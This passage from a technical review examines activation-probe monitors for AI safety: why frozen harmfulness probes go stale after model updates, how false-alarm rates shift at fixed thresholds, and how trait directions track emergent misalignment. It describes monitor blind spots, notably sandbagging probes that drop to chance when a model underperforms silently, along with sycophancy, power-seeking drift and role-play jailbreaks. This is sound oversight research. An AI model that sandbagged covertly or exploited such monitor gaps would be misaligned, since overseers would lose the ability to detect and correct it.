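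An independent test from April 2026 did this for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several open models. The experimenter computed each direction both from the difference between class averages and with logistic regression. Pushing activations along the directions changed the behaviour, but removing the directions often did not. For refusal in Gemma-2, removing the regression direction reduced refusals, but removing the difference of averages raised them by 3 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, removing the difference of averages reduced the behaviour, while removing the regression direction had no clear effect. This is probably because classes can also differ in incidental ways, such as formality or length, that help a probe detect the behaviour but play no part in producing it. When the experimenter removed the largest source of variation within each class before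 computing the averages for Gemma-2, removing the resulting direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

A failed removal does not prove that the property is unused, because later layers may rebuild the missing signal or the model may also encode the property in other directions.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well their fine-tuned models predicted a permitted continuation when the earlier part of the sequence contained deleted expansions. Prediction loss stayed near the best achievable value long after the models had stopped producing deleted expansions, and it rose only when the representations decayed. The models were still using those representations to interpret their input, but not to generate deleted expansions. For the chat models, the corresponding experiment would be to remove the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and see whether the remaining refusals disappear.

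## What happens to activation monitors when the model is updated

Cao and colleagues trained their harmfulness probe for research, but AI companies now run similar probes on live conversations. A company that updates its model and keeps the old probe needs to know whether it still works.

### How a score becomes an alarm

A monitor usually computes a probe score at every token and combines these into one score for the whole text. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several ways to do this. Averaging over all tokens worked poorly on long inputs, where a short dangerous passage gets lost among harmless text. A running average did better:

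EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the probe's score at token *t*. The monitor uses the highest value of the running average, so a single dangerous passage can trigger it.

If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A simple way to choose the threshold is to score a set of harmless prompts and set it so that only 1% of them exceed it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead minimises a weighted average of error rates for a monitor that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about computer security 2. Attacks are rare, so if a monitor flags even 1% of ordinary prompts, most of its alarms will be false.

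A linear probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model because it uses activations the model has already computed. By comparison, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In Anthropic's tests, a linear probe performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model.

Larger classifiers are still more accurate, so developers often use a probe as a first stage and send only suspicious inputs to a larger classifier. The cost per harmless input is then

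total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless inputs that the probe passes on. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and passes on 5% of harmless inputs to a classifier as expensive as the main model. The total is then 5.1% of the main model's cost, instead of 100% without the probe.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production version of this design, in which the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial and needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the group's earlier single classifier. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model. This gave a lower error than using Flash on every prompt, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty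 was large. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

### Two classes, usually far apart

These monitors all use two classes. Anthropic's 2025 probes were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons and half harmless. The 2026 system uses a single label, harmful or harmless, for each whole exchange.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) deliberately widened the gap between their classes. A language model rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and they discarded everything rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. Their probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike the training data. But at a threshold with 1% false alarms, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, even with the ambiguous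 cases removed. For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 study scored its classifiers only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Kramár and colleagues included difficult cases, such as harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and reported errors for each kind of prompt. The table compares a linear probe, a more elaborate probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

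| Prompts | Error | Linear probe | Elaborate probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | false alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Both probes raised false alarms about ten times as often on security questions as on ordinary prompts. The linear probe failed almost completely on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Its classes don't explain the failure, since the elaborate probe had the same two classes and was not trained on long prompts either.

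### Which monitors go stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Evan Duan, June 2026) is a benchmark of frozen probes. Duan trained four monitors on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The monitors read activations at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at six layers. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the monitors without retraining them, covering 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed.

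The type of update mattered most. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on top of a quantized model in 54%. AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven of the fine-tuned cases, but never after quantization alone.

The monitors also differed. The last column of the table gives the approximate distance between the classes, calculated from the median AUROCs using d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which assumes two normal distributions with equal spread.

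| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The closer a monitor's AUROC started to the maximum, the less often it dropped noticeably. Much of this is due to saturation, since an AUROC near the maximum changes little when separation falls. The monitors other than the one for personal information lost similar shares of their separation, but the one for harmful requests had more than four times as many large AUROC drops as the one for requests to refuse. The personal-information monitor lost a clearly larger share of its separation. Duan suggests that such narrow, surface-level features are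 easier to displace, but two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models specifically to remove personal information.

The most stable monitor used XSTest, whose two classes look the most alike to a human reader. But the monitor's starting AUROC of 0.993 means that the activations for the two classes were far apart, as they were for the two roles of "for" in Wilam's code model.

The drop in AUROC was also a poor guide to which monitors would detect less in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the high-stakes monitor lost a median of 12 percentage points of detection, compared with 7 for the personal-information monitor, even though the high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell only a sixth as much.

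The updated model's activations still contained most of the information the probe needed. Refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases where Duan tried it. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a matrix *A* that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the old probe *Ah* instead of the new activation *h*. This repaired all 111 stale cases in a smaller test. A case counted as repaired if it recovered half the loss or reached an AUROC above 0.70, which is a low bar, but the harmfulness and personal-information monitors returned almost exactly to their original AUROC.

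### Why a 35-degree turn did little harm

In October 2026, Tsatsos reported much better results for frozen probes. He took probes from four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and applied them to two successors of each model: a chat model and a distilled model trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. As described in the first section, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by up to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest barely changed.

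If the two classes are round clouds of equal width, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of their separation. At 35 degrees it keeps 82%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.85. The frozen probes did better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a refit probe achieved. Some of the turn may have been in directions that the probe does not measure.

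The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successor models, which hid part of the loss. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.897, only 0.011 below its score on the original. But a refit probe reached 0.930, so the frozen probe lost 0.033 by being out of date.

Tsatsos computed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was long or short. Distillation turned them by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to safety.

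The probes did much worse when the two classes were more alike. Tsatsos tested them on ordinary instructions and on prompts from OR-Bench, which includes toxic requests and harmless ones that only sound harmful. AUROC was 0.944 to 0.998 for toxic requests against ordinary instructions, but only 0.669 to 0.840 for toxic requests against the harmless ones that sound harmful. A classifier using only the text scored 0.640 on the second comparison, slightly below the weakest probe.

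At their default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same frozen probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts. The change in AUROC barely reflected this large increase in false alarms.

### Unchanged ranking, fifteen times the false alarms

In November, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how frozen probes perform after model updates, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained harmfulness probes on models with up to 9 billion parameters, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probes and threshold. They then tested the probes on 16 publicly released updates, and tested two of those updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases.

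The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell to less than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no case met Duan's criteria for a stale monitor. The table gives four examples, where "False alarms" is the ratio of the new rate to the old one, averaged over many random splits of the data. This is why the first figure in the table is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

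| Update | AUROC | False alarms | False alarms on XSTest's safe prompts | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 0.917 → 0.911 | ×17.4 | ×13.5 | 40% → 79% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 → 0.916 | ×3.2 | ×2.7 | 42% → 57% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 0.978 → 0.977 | ×1.2 | ×2.2 | 73% → 74% |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | ×0.06 | ×0.27 | 74% → 37% |

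In the last example, the monitor lost half its detections, but its AUROC almost didn't change. The Phi update would also have passed a check of the overall false-alarm rate, even though the probe flagged twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before.

AUROC misses these failures because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts shift together (see the section on distance from the boundary). If harmless scores are normally distributed, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score then rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and 9.2% of harmless prompts reach it. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores together accounted for the new false-alarm rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90% of the 63 cases for which they had registered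 this prediction. The change in the average alone did so in 73%.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can rise sharply even when only a small part of the activations' movement is along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or a safety dataset. The activations for harmless prompts moved an average of 29 units after training on instructions and 51 after training on safety data. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was −0.001 for instructions and 0.041 for safety data, so the activations moved about −0.04 and 2.1 units along that direction. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after training on instructions and 21 times its target after training on safety data.

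An operator can easily correct the false-alarm rate by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this correction, it brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. It does not always restore detection to its old level. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, detection at the new threshold was 63% on one dataset, down from 71% before the update, and 35% on the other, down from 40%.

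The failures occurred in eight of nine cases in one half of the study and three of nine in the other. The half with more failures mostly compared base models with their chat versions and gave both plain text without a chat format, while the other half mostly compared successive chat models in their own format. Shire and Kim cannot tell which difference was responsible.

### Why the studies disagree about AUROC

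All three studies found that a refit probe can still separate the classes well after an update, but their results differ on how often a frozen probe can. Duan found large AUROC drops in almost half of the fine-tuned cases, whereas Tsatsos and Shire and Kim found none in their main comparisons.

Token position may explain part of this. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues' probe also lost separation. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over all of the user's tokens. *Represented but misread* found that probes reading a text's own tokens transferred well between base and post-trained models, losing on average at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation at any depth. When Shire and Kim read only the last position, AUROC fell by 0.048 in one update, and two other updates made the monitor too permissive,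 which they had not done with averaging. However, Duan also tried probes on the model's response in 12 cases, and these lost even more AUROC than the probes on the prompt, which counts against this explanation.

The choice of layer probably also matters. Duan counted every tested layer, including poor ones, while the other two studies mainly report the layer that worked best on the original model. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106, and by up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large weights. The studies also used different fine-tuning data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Shire and Kim don't explain why their fine-tuning results differ from Duan's.

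The studies also reach different conclusions about repair. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones restored AUROC in Duan's stale cases. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map while keeping the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with the more flexible map, and in 13 of the 27 with a map that only rotates or reflects the activations. Mapping may still help when a probe's ranking has deteriorated, but the operator has to check the threshold afterwards.

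### When the training contrast is too easy

A monitor can also pass all of these checks and still be unable to detect the behaviour that matters. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the text states the behaviour. For example, the system prompt tells the model to underperform, or the model says in its reasoning that it will. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

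The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, which is almost chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

Other probes have relied on different shortcuts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes which seemed to detect whether a model recognises a test mostly responded to the structured format of benchmark questions. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

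*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words are removed. A score that far below chance means the probe almost always ranks harmless requests above malicious ones. The remaining words, or the removal itself, must have pushed the scores in the wrong direction, so the result shows that the probe depended on the removed words, but not how much else the activations contain.

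After an update, a probe that relies on an obvious cue will probably keep working on that cue. An operator who tests the sandbagging probe on conversations that announce the sandbagging might see an AUROC near 0.89 both before and after the update. But the probe was already at chance on silent sandbagging, so an update could make that behaviour much more common without changing the monitor's test score. No study has run this exact comparison, but the prediction follows from the two sandbagging scores.

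### A test procedure for monitors

The evidence supports testing a monitor after every update as follows:

1. Collect test prompts in separate groups: ordinary prompts, harmless prompts that look suspicious, obvious violations and subtle ones. Remove text that gives the answer away, and check how well a text-only classifier does on what remains.
2. Run the same prompts through the old and new models, with the probe, its preprocessing and its threshold frozen. Keep the chat format the same if possible. If the new model requires a new format, test the two changes separately.
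3. At the old threshold, record the rate of false alarms or missed violations for each group.
4. Choose a new threshold that restores the intended false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, and measure detection again.
5. Refit the probe on the new model with the original training prompts and labels. Compare it with the frozen probe at the same false-alarm rate.

The evidence is strongest for measuring false alarms at the old threshold and then resetting that threshold. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, an AUROC check based on Duan's criteria flagged only 2% of the layers where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Recounting alarms on stored harmless prompts flagged 94% of those layers and correctly cleared 89% of the others. The operator has to keep the prompts, because the old scores alone aren't enough.

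Kramár and colleagues' error rates, OR-Bench and the Phi update also provide direct evidence for separating the groups. Together they show that errors concentrate in borderline cases and can change there while the overall error rate stays nearly the same. The claim that training on borderline cases would make a monitor detect updates sooner is an inference from the geometry, because none of these studies trained a coarse and a fine monitor on the same activations.

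Comparing frozen and refit probes by AUROC is well supported, but using the comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate to diagnose a failure is partly inference. If a new threshold restores detection, the scores have mainly shifted. If the frozen probe still does worse than the refit one after its threshold is reset, its direction is probably out of date. If both do badly, the distinction may have become harder to read at that layer and position, or the refit probe may have had too few examples. If detection of subtle violations was already poor before the update, the operator needs different training data.

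The number of test prompts needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. The figures below are for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the old rate is known.

| Change to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts, 1% to 2% | about 800 |
| False alarms on ordinary prompts, 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 |
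| False alarms on suspicious but harmless prompts, 10% to 15% | about 250 |
| Detection of subtle violations, 70% to 60% | about 140 |

A rise to 15%, as in the Mistral update, would be obvious from 50 prompts, because they would produce seven or eight alarms instead of the usual one or none. Detecting a small change in a rare error takes far more prompts. Testing several groups also takes more prompts, because each group needs a stricter test.

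The false-alarm rate before the update is also uncertain. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts depends on the ten highest-scoring ones, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%. An operator who wants to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% therefore needs a large set of harmless prompts before the update as well as after it.

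## Measuring gradual drift without fixed classes

A researcher can track a slow change more directly, without sorting anything into classes, by choosing a direction in activation space and recording how far a model's average activation moves along it. The prompts need no labels, and running the same ones each time removes the noise that a varying mix of replies caused in the earlier four-class example.

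### Building a trait direction

Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used this method to watch for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the procedure has four steps:

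1. Write five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model that it is safe and responsible, and another that it has no safety constraints.
2. Combine each prompt with 30 questions and record the activation at the last token before the model's answer. This gives 150 activations on each side.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1: d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.
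4. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average their activations to get h̄ₖ, and compute the movement since the start: Δsₖ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d.

The directions come from the original model and stay fixed, like the weights of a frozen probe. Nghiem and colleagues also divided each movement by the length of the original average activation, because this length was 4.7 in Mistral 7B and 372 in Gemma 2 9B.

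This method still depends on classes, because each trait direction is the difference between two of them. A trait direction is in effect a two-class probe without a threshold, so movement perpendicular to all seven directions doesn't change any of the readings. Other researchers had found a direction in Qwen-2.5-14B that recurs across models with emergent misalignment. Only 0.34% of its squared length lay in the space spanned by the seven trait directions, about as much as expected for a random direction. The trait readings may therefore reflect changes that accompany misalignment more than the change that produces it.

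### One axis is not enough

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on seven datasets. They calibrated the monitor on four: insecure code, jailbroken answers, bad medical advice and harmless maths problems. They tested it on the other three: number sequences, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. A language model judged each checkpoint's answers to 72 questions, and the checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned.

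The seven readings moved mostly along a single axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variance (65.5% in the paper's first version, from June). Along this axis, harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises. Both harmless and harmful datasets moved the models in this direction, and the harmful ones usually moved them further. But two Llama runs that ended about equally far along the axis behaved very differently, with 2.9% misaligned answers in one and 29.2% in the other.

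The monitor therefore uses all seven readings. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers. The table gives the results on 468 checkpoints (217 of them dangerous) from the three test datasets. Every input was tested with the same type of predictor.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
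|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Distance the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

With the seven readings, AUROC was 0.989. The number of directions doesn't explain the improvement over a single axis, since seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9%. Three of the original traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) alone reproduced the full monitor's decisions. Extra directions, like extra classes, help only if the activations' movement along them is informative.

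The choice of predictor also affected the error rates. A linear model given the same seven readings missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 468 independent checkpoints.

### Do activations change before behaviour?

A developer could stop a bad training run early if activations changed before behaviour did, and a small exploratory experiment from 2026 suggests that they do. The experimenter fine-tuned two Llama models on medical advice that was between 5% and 100% harmful, and measured the cosine distance between their activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% harmful advice, the distance was already 28% of its value with 100%. Language models that judged the answers flagged a meaningful share only at 100% harmful advice,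 or at 50% after an automated search for more revealing questions.

Nghiem and colleagues found that the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised its alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers and set its alarm at the rate that defines a dangerous checkpoint. A perfect monitor would raise the alarm at the first checkpoint to reach that rate, even if the activations had started moving long before. The alarm's timing therefore tests the monitor's accuracy and gives little evidence about when the activations begin to move.

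A different problem with the low-dose result is that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. Because a distance is never negative, these random differences add to it instead of cancelling out. Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so 28% of the full distance means about 53% of the full angle. Perhaps a twentieth of the harmful data does produce half the full change in angle, but random variation could give a similar figure. The experimenter did not report a second model trained on good advice, which would have shown how large that variation is.

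Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, provides a better test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share of harmful answers, and took trait readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code. Kaplan measured behaviour with 180 questions about whether the model would decline options that expand its own resources or role, and tested it with and without reasoning before it answered. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. The trait reading is a percentage of the shift at the full dose, and the last two columns give the drop in aligned answers in percentage points.

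| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Drop, reasoning off | Drop, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

With reasoning off, the activations did not clearly shift ahead of the behaviour. At a 75% dose, both the reading and the behaviour had covered 71% of their full shift. At 25%, neither change stood out much from the noise. Two training runs with different seeds differed by 16% of the full shift in the power-seeking reading, and the behavioural test could reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more. At 7.5%, most trait readings were close to zero. This counts against a large early movement at a 5% dose, though the activations could have moved in directions that the traits don't cover.

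Kaplan took the readings at the end of the prompt, with reasoning off. They seem far ahead of behaviour with reasoning on, which barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%, but this gap is mainly due to running the same model in two different ways. In a separate run at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop in aligned answers from 21 points to 5. Part of the effect is saturation, which affects behavioural tests as well as probes. With reasoning on, a second language model that scored replies from 1 to 7 gave the top score to 97% of replies from the version trained on correct advice. Saturation can't explain all of the effect, since a 30-point drop would be visible even from a starting point near 100%.

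Kaplan's other model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives the best sign that the reading really does shift ahead of behaviour. At a 75% dose, its power-seeking reading had made 94% of its full shift and its behaviour 61%, though this result comes from a single training run at that dose.

Whether the internal signal comes first thus depends heavily on the behavioural test. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model. Activation readings need far fewer prompts because every prompt gives a number, whereas only an occasional answer is misaligned. But using more prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Choosing different test prompts changed Kaplan's readings by only 1% to 3%, whereas changing the training seed moved some of them by about 20% of the full shift.

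### False alarms from harmless training

A sensitive measure is of little use if it flags every update. In Kaplan's study, training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift from harmful content, yet the model's answers became no more self-interested. A trait direction's name is therefore a poor guide to what movement along it means. Kaplan recommends comparing a suspect fine-tune with a matched one on harmless data, as in the table above.

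In a similar comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same prompts. Models trained on the dangerous advice gave 7.4% to 26.4% misaligned answers, and those trained on the safe answers gave less than 0.5%. In Llama and Qwen, safe training moved the seven readings 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% and 39% as high. Without recalibration, the monitors missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. The combination of readings distinguished the two kinds of training much better than the distance alone.

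This depends on calibration with examples of misaligned behaviour. When Nghiem and colleagues left the three harmful-advice datasets out of an expanded calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Leaving out the extreme sports data as well raised the miss rate to 68%, because most of the models then had few dangerous examples to learn from.

The monitors also transferred unevenly to new settings. On models trained by updating all the weights instead of using LoRA, AUROC stayed above 0.92, but at the old threshold the monitors missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints, much as frozen safety probes did after updates. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. For models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, even recalibration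 did not produce a reliable monitor.

### Drift within a conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far chat models move from their usual assistant character during a conversation. Three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard or ghost, and also as themselves. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses that stayed in character. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. They derived this direction by contrasting responses, whereas Nghiem and colleagues contrasted prompts.

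Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. They projected the tested models' responses onto the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Much of this drift was a response to the latest message rather than a movement that built up from turn to turn. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. In one conversation, a model playing a broker of illegal information returned to the assistant range after a series of practical requests. The conversations also differ in subject, so some of the difference in activations may come from the words rather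 than the character.

To test whether position on the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 conversation openings in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The position after the opening correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variance. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, harmfulness depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the assistant doesn't identify which role the model has taken on.

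The axis does affect behaviour, however. If *v* is its direction and τ is a minimum value for the activation's component along it, the edited activation is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

This raises an activation's component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Applying the edit at several layers reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests.

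### Reading the difference itself

Trait directions and the Assistant Axis require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Activation differencing starts from the movement and tries to interpret it afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

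δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the fine-tuned model − hⱼ of the original model)

They interpreted this vector by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name the words the vector corresponds to. They also added it to the activations while the model was writing, which makes the text more like the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words including "Culinary", and the second led the model to put cake into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

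Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language-model agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. When it could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so in 39%.

These test models probably exaggerate how well the method would work on ordinary updates. Each was trained on data about a single theme, and Minder and colleagues suspect that it overfitted by representing that theme all the time. When they replaced the activation's component along δ̄ with the original model's, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data, and two of three did better on ordinary text. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text during training weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts of ordinary and themed data, no agent averaged more than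 2 out of 5, roughly the score for naming the general topic. Broad training like that used to produce a chat model left little or no readable trace.

The objection also applies to the trait studies because they used narrow datasets. Kaplan's comparison with correct advice removes the movement caused by the medical topic, but the harmful answers still share a theme. A commercial update that mixes many kinds of data might move the average activation less, or in several directions that partly cancel.

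### Older tests for a changed distribution

Statisticians had studied the underlying problem long before language models. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, examined a version that goes back to at least 2003:

1. Label the examples in one set 0 and those in the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into training and test sets.
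3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Check whether its accuracy on the *n* test examples exceeds 50% by more than chance allows.

If the distributions are identical, accuracy on n test examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level, and the test has about an 81% chance of detecting a difference if the true accuracy is 54%.

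One could train a classifier to distinguish the old model's activations from the new model's, using different prompts in the training and test sets. This would need no classes of behaviour, but it could saturate as a coarse probe can. If fine-tuning shifts all the activations in some direction by much more than their normal spread in that direction, the classifier will be almost perfect, and its accuracy cannot distinguish a moderate update from a large one.

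The test loses information by counting only correct answers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that such counts can have high variance and that a continuous loss could replace them. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. Their ratio, multiplied by a known constant, estimates the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. When both distributions are known, a test based on the likelihood ratio is the most powerful possible.

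Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how much discarding the probabilities weakens shift detection. They took image classifiers with ten classes and altered the test set, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing images of one class. The soft method compares the distribution of each class's probability before and after the change. The hard method compares only how often the classifier predicts each class. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected and the result for a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones.

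| New images | Soft | Hard | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

With the same ten classes, the soft method detected about as many shifts from 100 images as the hard method did from 1,000. The two methods also used different statistical tests, which may explain part of the gap. These experiments changed the inputs and kept the classifier fixed, whereas a model update does the reverse, but continuous scores have an advantage for the same reason in both cases.

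### From movement to meaning

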